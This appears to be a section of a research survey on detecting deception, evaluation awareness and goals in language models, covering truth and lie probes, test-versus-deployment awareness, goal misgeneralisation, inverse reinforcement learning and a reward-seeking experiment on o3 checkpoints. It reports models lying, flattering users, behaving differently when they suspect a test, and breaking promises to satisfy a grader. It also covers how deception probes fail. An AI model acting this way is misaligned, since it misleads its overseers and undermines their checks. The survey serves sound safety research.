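This design only works if we know the cue. That is easy when we chose the training data ourselves, but Dubiński and colleagues think nobody is likely to guess it otherwise. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that makes a model adopt Adolf Hitler's persona, adding a system prompt meant to stop the persona from spreading to other contexts. The persona returned in some of the models under system prompts that shared only a few words with the original, and even under a prompt that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters.

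## Can changes of context isolate deception?

Researchers can usually recognise emergent misalignment from a model's answers. Deception is harder to recognise, because the same false sentence could be a lie, an honest mistake or a line in a story.

### What counts as deception

Smith and colleagues use examples from animals to distinguish strategic deception from simpler kinds. A stick insect deceives predators through its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player's bluff is strategic because the player makes it for the sake of what the opponent will come to believe. We can look for the difference by changing the audience. If a dog whines at the door because it wants to play outside, and keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors.

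Deception in a language model might involve at least four latent factors: what the model believes, what it says, whether it intends to mislead anyone, and whether it believes someone is testing it. The table shows how deception differs from error and role-play.

| Case | The statement is false | The model holds it false | The model aims to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Yes | No | No |
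| Role-play | Often | Often | No |
| Lie told to mislead | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading truth | No | No | Yes |

Benchmarks often use a broader category than strategic deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Liars' Bench, which contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. It counts a statement as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false, and takes the model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. This definition doesn't require an intent to mislead, so a detector could do well on the benchmark without detecting that intent.

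### How negated statements corrected truth probes

The clearest case of a change of context correcting a concept direction concerns truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on a model's activations for simple true and false statements. A probe trained on other topics classified 82.6% of statements about scientific facts correctly. On negated versions of these statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 40.8%, worse than guessing. Adding the original statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it to only 52.6%.

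Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions. They approximate the activation vector of a statement as

a = μ + τt_G + τp·t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

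Going from false to true therefore changes the activations by 2(t_G + t_P) in affirmative statements and by 2(t_G − t_P) in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns something close to t_G + t_P. Its product with the change in negated statements is proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²,

so the probe gets negated statements backwards whenever t_P is longer than t_G. With both kinds of statement, we can add the two changes to recover t_G and subtract them to recover t_P. CARE separates shared and context-specific directions in a similar way.

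The researchers tested this on LLaMA3-8B by leaving out one topic at a time. The general direction classified affirmative and negated statements well, while the polarity-sensitive direction was wrong about nearly all the negated ones. Their full classifier reached 94% accuracy on new topics, but so did ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture, so the improvement there came from the varied data. The classifier did better than logistic regression on lies that the model told in role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. It classified 95% of clear cases correctly, compared with 79%. (A later presentation of *Truth is Universal* gave 93.8%.)

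The researchers found no third direction of similar importance when they added statements with "and" and "or". But after they removed the first two directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, so the model also has features that track truth within a single topic.

### Do the probes transfer to other kinds of lie?

Most later studies evaluate probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and one below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers above lies.

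Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical claims. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on two further kinds of lie:

- **Sycophantic lying.** The model changes its answer to a science question after a user who claims expertise gives a different one.
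- **Expectation-inverted lying.** A prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

The expectation-inverted dataset separates whether a statement is false from whether it violates the user's expectations, two factors that usually go together. A probe trained on it scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of statement, which is consistent with the probe having learned to treat true statements as lies.

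A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside specific ones, and that training on one kind of lie fails to find the general ones. However, a direction that works on every dataset doesn't have to correspond to a shared factor. Suppose a model encodes truth along a different direction vₖ for each kind of statement, these directions are all perpendicular, and only one is in use at a time. The sum v₁ + … + v_K then separates true from false statements of every kind, although the model has no general factor for truth.

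Their steering results give some support to this reading. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the specific directions usually strengthened the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while steering with the general direction weakened it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions may be sums of specific ones, which would make them useful for monitoring but not for steering.

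They also found that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether probes transfer. It explained 56% of the variation in transfer, compared with 98% for a version that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more,

wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv),

where w and v are the probes' directions and Σ is the covariance of the test data. Plain cosines, which the studies of emergent misalignment used, may therefore miss some agreement between directions.

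Transfer can also depend on the training stage, so a contrast that works at one checkpoint may fail at a later one. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in their chat versions.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth probes transferred well between short conversations that end with a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie comes earlier. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of every conversation improved transfer considerably. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for lies transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, but each domain had only 12 facts and all the lies followed the same template. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template, and varying only the topic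 can't rule this out.

### Different instructions produce different probes

Researchers often train deception probes on contrasting instructions instead of true and false statements. They put the same partial statement, such as "The blue whale is the...", after a prompt to act as an honest person and after a prompt to act as a deceptive one. The statement stops before it becomes true or false, so the probe has to learn how the two prompts affect the activations.

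In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of prompts, statements, layers and tokens. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the statements. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. We would expect this if each pair of prompts changes a somewhat different set of factors.

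The standard pair of prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. The best single probe, chosen on separate data, reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset from a set based on prompts about specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain was on a dataset of lies told under pressure about facts the model knows, where the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. The 0.797 average is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each probe using its test results. Their experiments with synthetic data suggest that we can get much of the gain without test results if we know which kind of deception to look for.

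### Deception without a false statement

A truth probe may miss deception that uses only true statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of a witness, Bronston, who was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied truthfully that his company had had one, which falsely suggested that he had never had one himself.

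Berger gave three small models 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth to choose from. When the prompt asked for deception without lying and included two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading truth 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 67 times. Mistral 7B mostly chose the honest answer.

Berger then trained truth probes and applied them to the three kinds of answer. In Llama, a probe trained on isolated statements flagged 84% of the lies, only 54% of the misleading truths and 23% of the honest answers. When Berger trained and tested the probe on statements that each followed a question in a short dialogue, it flagged 84% of the lies, 74% of the misleading truths and 7% of the honest answers.

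The change of context clearly helped, but it isn't obvious what the new probe detects. Berger ran prewritten answers through the model without any instruction to deceive, so the model itself wasn't trying to mislead. The probe may respond to answers that don't quite fit the question, which is often true of misleading answers and of lies.

### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

One way to prevent a probe from relying on wording is to compare lies with honest answers that use the same sentence. Al Zami and colleagues did this with a part of Liars' Bench in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they answer correctly in other contexts. The benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.12 on these lies.

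On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge. A rule that flags every denial, without using any activations, scores 0.916. A high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects lying.

The researchers tested persona directions, which contrast deceptive role-play with honest role-play. In three of four models, one such direction at the middle layers ranked lies across the benchmark better than probes trained on single datasets did. But on Llama, the persona directions mostly tracked the wording of denials. They did no better than random directions when the researchers kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

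The researchers computed a second direction by varying what the model knew. They inserted the same scripted denials after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then took the difference in average activations. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth.

This design controls the reply but not the question, and a classifier that read only the text could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time, or 86% for a later set of matched questions. The direction also concerns knowledge rather than intent, so it can help identify a lie only when we already know the model is denying knowledge.

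### How researchers label lies

Instructed lies are easy to label. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) labels a reply in data from Liars' Bench as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly.

Smith and colleagues give several reasons such labels may not identify strategic deception. In one benchmark scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice, which suggests it treated the prompt as fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who was most likely to write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often named AI safety researchers.

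In another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question and said that a correct answer would help build a weapon. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong answer and then said it had done so deliberately. This disclosure makes it unlikely that the model was trying to mislead the user.

A prompt may also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to give up this identity. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. A small change of context might therefore change the model's belief in one case and its honesty in another.

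Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to get better labels by training models to keep secrets. They trained some models to believe that the user was a particular gender, to use this belief when relevant, and to deny it when asked. To check that the models held the belief, they looked for it in the models' written reasoning and gave them new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the speaker's gender affects the grammar. One model used the trained gender in 60% of the new cases and another in 78%.

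They then compared detectors on these trained-in lies and on lies induced by prompts. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained-in | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
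| Probe applied to the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

An AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies, but the researchers had selected those cases because the reasoning revealed what the model believed.

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) introduced the classifier based on unrelated questions and reported that it generalised from instructed lies to models fine-tuned to lie, but here it did no better than chance. The probe trained on instructions still ranked many trained-in lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but its threshold was misplaced. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how an influential 2025 study had set its own threshold, and correcting it lowered the share of lies detected from at least 96% to 73%.

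The researchers trained every detector separately on each fine-tuned model, so a change in the encoding can't by itself explain the drop. When they induced the same gender secrets by prompting instead, the "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, so fine-tuning seems to have caused its decline. The other two detectors did poorly even on the prompted secrets, so they probably don't generalise to this kind of lie.

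Labels can be improved only so far, because confirming that a model believes something it denies already requires a way to detect lies. The models' own confessions aren't a reliable way to do this. According to an online summary of *Did you lie?*, Llama 3.3 70B confessed to hidden goals and similar behaviours on 17% to 27% of yes-or-no questions, although nobody had trained it to have them.

### What invariance across instructed lies can show

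If a direction separates deceptive from honest answers in fifty different contexts where the model is told whether to deceive, that is good evidence that it will work in another such context. It may still fail to detect lies that the model tells without being instructed to.

Let i be a model's intent to mislead, and let c be its compliance with an instruction to be dishonest. If both are 1 in every deceptive answer and 0 in every honest one, the activations always differ by a_i + a_c, where a_i and a_c are the directions for the two factors. This difference is invariant, but it combines intent with compliance. If the model instead treats the instructions as role-play and has no intent to mislead, the activations always differ by a_c. If a_i and a_c are also perpendicular, an unprompted lie scores zero along this invariant direction.

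Adding more instructed contexts doesn't help, because c changes in all of them. We would need some contexts in which the model is instructed to say false things and does so but misleads no one, as in a game whose rules everyone knows, and others in which it misleads someone without being instructed to.

Some probes transfer beyond direct instructions. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a probe trained on instructions scored above 0.96 on scenarios where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a test. But Smith and colleagues point out that the insider-trading scenario gives the model an elaborate character to play, so it may not be an example of strategic deception either. They argue only that nobody can test generalisation yet, not that it will fail.

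### Can models tell tests from deployment?

One way to look for unprompted deception is to compare a model's activations in tests and in deployment. If the model behaves well only when it believes someone is testing it, the difference in activations would reflect that belief and might also reflect a factor for deception.

Researchers use probes to measure a model's belief that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) takes the difference between the average activations for test prompts and for deployment prompts, then scores the resulting direction on a separate dataset. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, matched for style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents the task as a request for help and the other as a test.

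*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that probes for evaluation awareness generalise well and that models may readily recognise current deception tests as artificial. The scenarios researchers use to study deception may therefore also change whether a model believes it is being tested.

Some apparent test awareness is only sensitivity to format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) crossed content with format, putting test content in the format of a deployment conversation and vice versa. The models then largely lost the ability to identify tests, with a best AUROC of 0.622. A neutral rewrite of another dataset disrupted 13 of 36 models. But a probe trained on the original format still scored at least 0.98, so the activations still distinguished tests from deployment when the models' answers no longer did.

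Steering gives some evidence that this representation affects behaviour. In the same study, steering an 8-billion-parameter model made it label every deployment prompt as a test, while steering in random directions did not. Steering towards "evaluation" also made harmful requests succeed slightly more often, and steering towards "deployment" reduced their success rate by up to 7.5 percentage points.

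Developers have begun to compare training checkpoints too. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's 2025 finding that the model's internal recognition of tests "grew more salient during training". According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became active more often during post-training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less, and in some cases misaligned behaviour increased. This is the opposite of the effect in the 8-billion-parameter model, so test awareness may affect behaviour differently across models or tasks. Even with the features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

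Test awareness has already made some results unusable. Willison, a software developer and blogger, quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results for a set of extreme scenarios because the model often said it was in a test and Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real situation. In the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour were modest.

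These checkpoint comparisons show that training can change test awareness, which makes checkpoints less suitable for isolating deception. If a later checkpoint deceives less in tests, training may have reduced its tendency to deceive, made it better at recognising tests, or both.

### Separating deception from test awareness

A simplified causal diagram shows the problem:

test or deployment → belief about being tested → intent to mislead → answer

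incentive to deceive → intent to mislead

belief about being tested → activations ← intent to mislead

Moving from deployment to a test changes the model's belief about being tested, which in turn changes its intent to mislead. Both affect the activations, so the difference in activations between the two settings combines their effects.

Suppose the activations are (t, d), where t is the belief about being tested and d is the intent to mislead. The table shows the averages of t and d in four contexts.

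| | Nothing to gain by deceiving | Something to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like deployment | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Looks like a test | (1, 0) | (1, ½) |

If we compare only the two contexts in the right-hand column, the test differs from deployment by (1, −½). Most of this vector is test awareness, and more conversations of the same kind wouldn't separate its two parts.

The other comparisons separate test awareness from intent. When the model has nothing to gain by deceiving, the difference between a test and deployment is (1, 0), the direction for test awareness. If we keep the apparent setting fixed and change the incentive, the difference is (0, 1) in deployment and (0, ½) in a test, both along the direction for intent.

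In causal representation learning terms, changing the setting intervenes on the model's belief about being tested, and changing the incentive intervenes on its intent to mislead. Changing the incentive is an imperfect intervention because the intent still depends on its other causes, so theorems that require perfect interventions don't strictly apply.

The incentive also has to leave the model's test awareness unchanged, which may be the hardest condition to meet. A scenario that gives a model a strong reason to lie often looks contrived, and therefore like a test. Researchers could check whether a probe for test awareness gives the same score with and without the incentive, provided the probe doesn't merely detect format. They should also vary the kind of incentive, because offering money in every case would make it hard to separate the intent to mislead from the topic of money.

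Another option is to compare checkpoints on prompts that give no clue to whether they are tests. The commentator Zvi points out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that some of Anthropic's tests used situations the model could easily have met in deployment, and that its behaviour improved on those too. If the model's belief about being tested is the same at both checkpoints, that belief can't explain a difference in behaviour between them. But a later checkpoint may suspect a test even without a clue, so researchers would have to measure the belief at each checkpoint.

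## Can changes of environment or training reveal a model's goals?

A model that intends to mislead usually does so to achieve some further goal, such as finishing a task or earning a high score. Goals are hard to observe because two models with different goals behave identically wherever both goals lead to the same actions. To tell the goals apart, we need a setting where they lead to different actions.

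### The coin and the right-hand end

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

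On the training levels, an agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the right-hand end behave the same way and earn the same reward, so more data from those levels wouldn't distinguish them. Even on the changed levels, the score alone is a poor guide to the agent's goal, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent could have scored higher just by avoiding hazards better, and it kept moving right after passing the coin.

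Moving the coin still leaves several possible goals, because the agent could be trying to reach the wall at the right-hand end of the level or just to move right. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which suggests that its goal was to move right. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and adding a coin made no discernible difference to those values. So two parts of one agent had learned different goals, and neither was the intended one. If we had looked for the agent's goal in the critic's activations, we would have found one that didn't control its behaviour.

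A little variety in training can prevent the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also learned to find them elsewhere. In a maze game, though, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner, and it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large region.

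One proposal is to use causal representation learning to counter goal misgeneralisation. An agent would learn a causal model of human preferences, and could ask for demonstrations in settings designed to separate features that usually occur together. The proposal's acknowledged limitations are that causal models are hard to learn and may require too many resources to compete with ordinary deep learning, and that no method can separate perfectly correlated features. An agent that had learned human preferences correctly might also fail to act on them. The proposal concerns what an agent learns about people's goals, and finding the agent's own goals is a separate problem.

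### Recovering a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much we can learn about the reward this way. In each state s, the agent takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′. It discounts future rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. It also gets a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping its choices random. As a result, it takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one.

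Let V(s) be the total discounted reward, including the bonus, that the agent can expect from state s onwards. If the agent behaves optimally, the probability π(a|s) that it takes action a satisfies

λ log π(a|s) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

Actions are more likely if they pay well now or lead to a valuable state. Rearranging gives

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

We can't observe V, but we can estimate π by watching the agent. Cao and colleagues prove that whichever function we choose for V, this formula returns a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. Many rewards fit the behaviour because there are nk rewards to find, where n is the number of states and k the number of actions, but the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so we get only n(k − 1) independent numbers from the behaviour. That leaves one unknown for every state.

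Suppose a student chooses each evening between revising and watching a film, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and revises on 69% of evenings. The log-odds of revising are then 0.8. The student may enjoy revising more than films, by 0.8, and gain nothing else from it, or may enjoy it less, by 1, but gain 2 from it the next day, since −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. Observing more evenings won't tell us which. Now suppose we observe a second student who has the same tastes but cares less about tomorrow, with γ = 0.5. If the students enjoy revising more than films, the second will also revise on 69% of evenings. If they revise for the next day's gain, the second student's log-odds will be −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, and that student will revise on half of evenings.

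The general argument uses the same comparison. Let two agents share a reward but have different discount factors or act in environments with different dynamics, and mark everything that belongs to the second agent with a tilde. Both versions of the formula must give the same R(s, a), so

λ log π(a|s) − λ log π̃(a|s) = γE[V(s′)] − V(s) − γ̃Ẽ[Ṽ(s′)] + Ṽ(s).

We know the left side from the agents' behaviour. The right side is linear in the unknown values V and Ṽ, so we have nk equations for 2n unknowns. Adding a constant to every reward never changes what an agent does, so we can at best recover the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is possible exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank 2n − 1.

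The condition fails if the agent's actions have consequences that are too similar. If revising and watching a film led to the same situation the next day, changing γ would reveal nothing about the reward. Cao and colleagues add that when the condition nearly fails, small errors in the estimated behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

The reward stays the same while the consequences of actions vary, much as the encoding in the theorems for latent factors stays the same while the factors vary in enough different ways.

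Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguities that experiments can remove from those they can't. Whether an agent's goal is the coin or the right-hand end is an example of what they call experimental unidentifiability, since the two goals lead to different behaviour in some environment. If researchers can choose any dynamics, they need only a small number of environments to remove this kind of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability remains, because adding a constant to a reward or changing its units doesn't affect behaviour in any environment. The units are unknown here because Amin and Singh's agents always take the best action, so their behaviour never shows how much better that action is. Experiments also can't rule out that an agent is indifferent to everything, since such an agent might do anything.

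Rolland and colleagues also prove that if the state includes a variable the agent can't influence, such as the weather, no number of environments is enough to identify the full reward, even up to a constant. An agent might greatly value sunny days, but its behaviour won't show this if nothing it does makes them more likely. This matters little for predicting what the agent will do, as long as the weather stays out of its control.

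All these results assume that the agent behaves optimally and that we know how its actions change the world. For a language model in conversation, a state is the whole text so far, and the dynamics include how people and software respond. Nobody could write down such a system in full, so we can use the theory mainly to decide what kind of variation to look for.

### The reward implied by a fine-tuning run

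Fine-tuning allows a simpler calculation. In preference-based training, developers usually reward a model for good answers and penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π₀ is the starting model, and KL measures how far the new model's answer probabilities are from the old ones. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old. The best possible model is

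π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

This is an exponential tilt like the ones that shift latent factors between environments, but applied to the model's answers. It is also a simpler case of the earlier formula for R. The whole answer counts as one action with no state after it, so the future-value term disappears and the only unknown left is a constant for each prompt. That constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt.

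Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability before fine-tuning, and with probabilities of 88% and 12% afterwards. The log-odds of the first answer rise from 0 to log(0.88/0.12), or about 2, so its reward exceeded the second answer's by about 2β. Now suppose that on another prompt the probabilities go from 10% and 90% to 45% and 55%. The log-odds again rise by about 2, so the reward gap is the same, although the fine-tuned model still slightly prefers the answer with the lower reward. If we had looked only at the fine-tuned model, we would have inferred the wrong sign for the reward gap.

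The calculation recovers the reward that the training acted on only if the training reached the optimum. Real runs stop early and may not follow this objective exactly. We can also compute a log-ratio for any two models that give every answer some probability, regardless of how the second was produced. If developers fine-tuned a model to imitate recipes, the formula would return a "reward" for text that resembles recipes, even though the training used no reward.

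The log-ratio also doesn't describe a goal represented inside the model. If we applied it to the agent in the coin game, it would favour moves towards the coin on the training levels, where those are also moves to the right. On levels with the coin elsewhere, it would favour running past the coin, which the training never specifically rewarded. So on prompts unlike the training data, the log-ratio shows how the training generalised. Comparing it with the reward the developers intended could help detect goal misgeneralisation, but wouldn't identify the cause in the model's activations.

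### What an agent's adaptability reveals

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Their agent makes one decision after being told what has changed. If it chooses optimally under every mixture of a broad class of interventions, then in almost all cases we can work out from its choices alone which variables affect its utility, how they cause one another, and with what probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, we can recover an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall.

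The proof finds the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella whenever it thinks rain is more likely than not. We tell it that somebody will make it rain with probability p, and that otherwise the weather will be as usual. The agent starts taking the umbrella when p reaches 0.375. If q is the usual chance of rain, then 0.375 + 0.625q = 0.5, so the agent must believe that q is 0.2.

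This calculation requires knowing what the agent wants, and Richens and Everitt assume a known utility function throughout. An agent that takes an umbrella only when the chance of rain is above 60%, and believes the usual chance is 36%, would also switch at 0.375. In this example, we can separate belief from preference with another kind of change. If we tell the agents that somebody will make it rain with probability p and keep it dry otherwise, their beliefs about ordinary weather become irrelevant. The agent with the 60% threshold then switches at 0.6, and the other switches at 0.5.

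The theorem therefore gives us the agent's model of the world rather than its goal. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the variables that matter to the agent, which excludes most of what an agent does over several steps. *General agents contain world models* (2025) studies agents with many different goals and finds that an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need to learn how its environment changes. It also cautions that a description can fit an agent's behaviour without being something the agent has learned. For example, we can find beliefs and a utility function that fit a policy of choosing at random, but the policy doesn't need them.

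*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

The paper's main example is a mouse that stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. Going right therefore gets it the cheese with probability 0.7. If we usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start going left.

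Kenton and colleagues also use such changes to distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The mouse adapts to how slippery the ice is, so it appears to care about where it ends up. If we make its chance of getting the cheese independent of its position, it stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

A change of environment can reveal an agent's goals only if the agent learns of the change before it settles on a policy. If we moved the cheese only once, without warning, the mouse would go right as usual. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues don't generally count a trained reinforcement-learning policy with fixed weights as an agent, though they do count the policy together with its training process. A language model is a less clear case, because it may adapt without retraining when a prompt describes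 a change in the consequences of its actions.

Goal-directed systems can also violate the assumption that an intervention changes one mechanism and leaves the others alone. Moving the cheese changes how the mouse's position affects its success, but the mouse's decision rule changes in response. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their model violates the usual assumption of independent mechanisms. If a language model pursues a goal, changing only what its actions achieve could likewise affect many of its latent factors at once.

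### Attempts to infer language models' rewards

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models whose reward they knew. They fine-tuned two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. They paired non-toxic outputs from each fine-tuned model with toxic outputs from its starting version, and trained a linear function of the activations to score the non-toxic text higher. These functions classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy, slightly better than the reward models used in training.

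This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the pairs by toxicity. Any method that learned to tell the two groups apart would have become a toxicity classifier, even if the fine-tuning had also rewarded something else, such as short answers. A fairer test would use unsorted outputs from both models and check whether the method identifies what the fine-tuning changed.

Joselowitz and colleagues also note that many rewards fit the same outputs. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) handles this by keeping a probability distribution over possible rewards and checking how far it narrows as evidence accumulates. It then fine-tunes a model with the inferred reward to see whether that reward is useful. Using a distribution makes the ambiguity more explicit, but the distribution can narrow only if the evidence distinguishes the candidates. With data from the original coin levels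 alone, it should remain divided between the coin and the right-hand end, unless the researchers' prior assumptions favour one. *IR³* (2026) uses a contrastive form of inverse reinforcement learning to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted.

Other researchers look for goals in a model's activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that behaviour alone can mislead, since an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. The researchers trained probes to detect where an agent believed it and its goal were, and what steps it planned to take. They used these readings to judge whether the agent's actions made sense given its beliefs, which helps distinguish a mistaken belief from a lack of purpose. But a probe for the goal's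 location detects a belief about the world, and the agent might represent that location without wanting to go there.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on a language model's goals. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's outputs. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the paper calls reward-seeking. Both produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

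This case is harder than the coin example. Moving the coin in a few training levels helps because an agent that always runs right loses reward in those levels. A model that correctly predicts its grader never loses reward, however varied the training tasks are, so training can't penalise it for seeking reward.

Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed by fine-tuning two copies of it on different sets of synthetic documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. They left the grader's preference out of the prompt because the model might not have believed it, or might have taken it for a test and acted accordingly.

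The tested checkpoints came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

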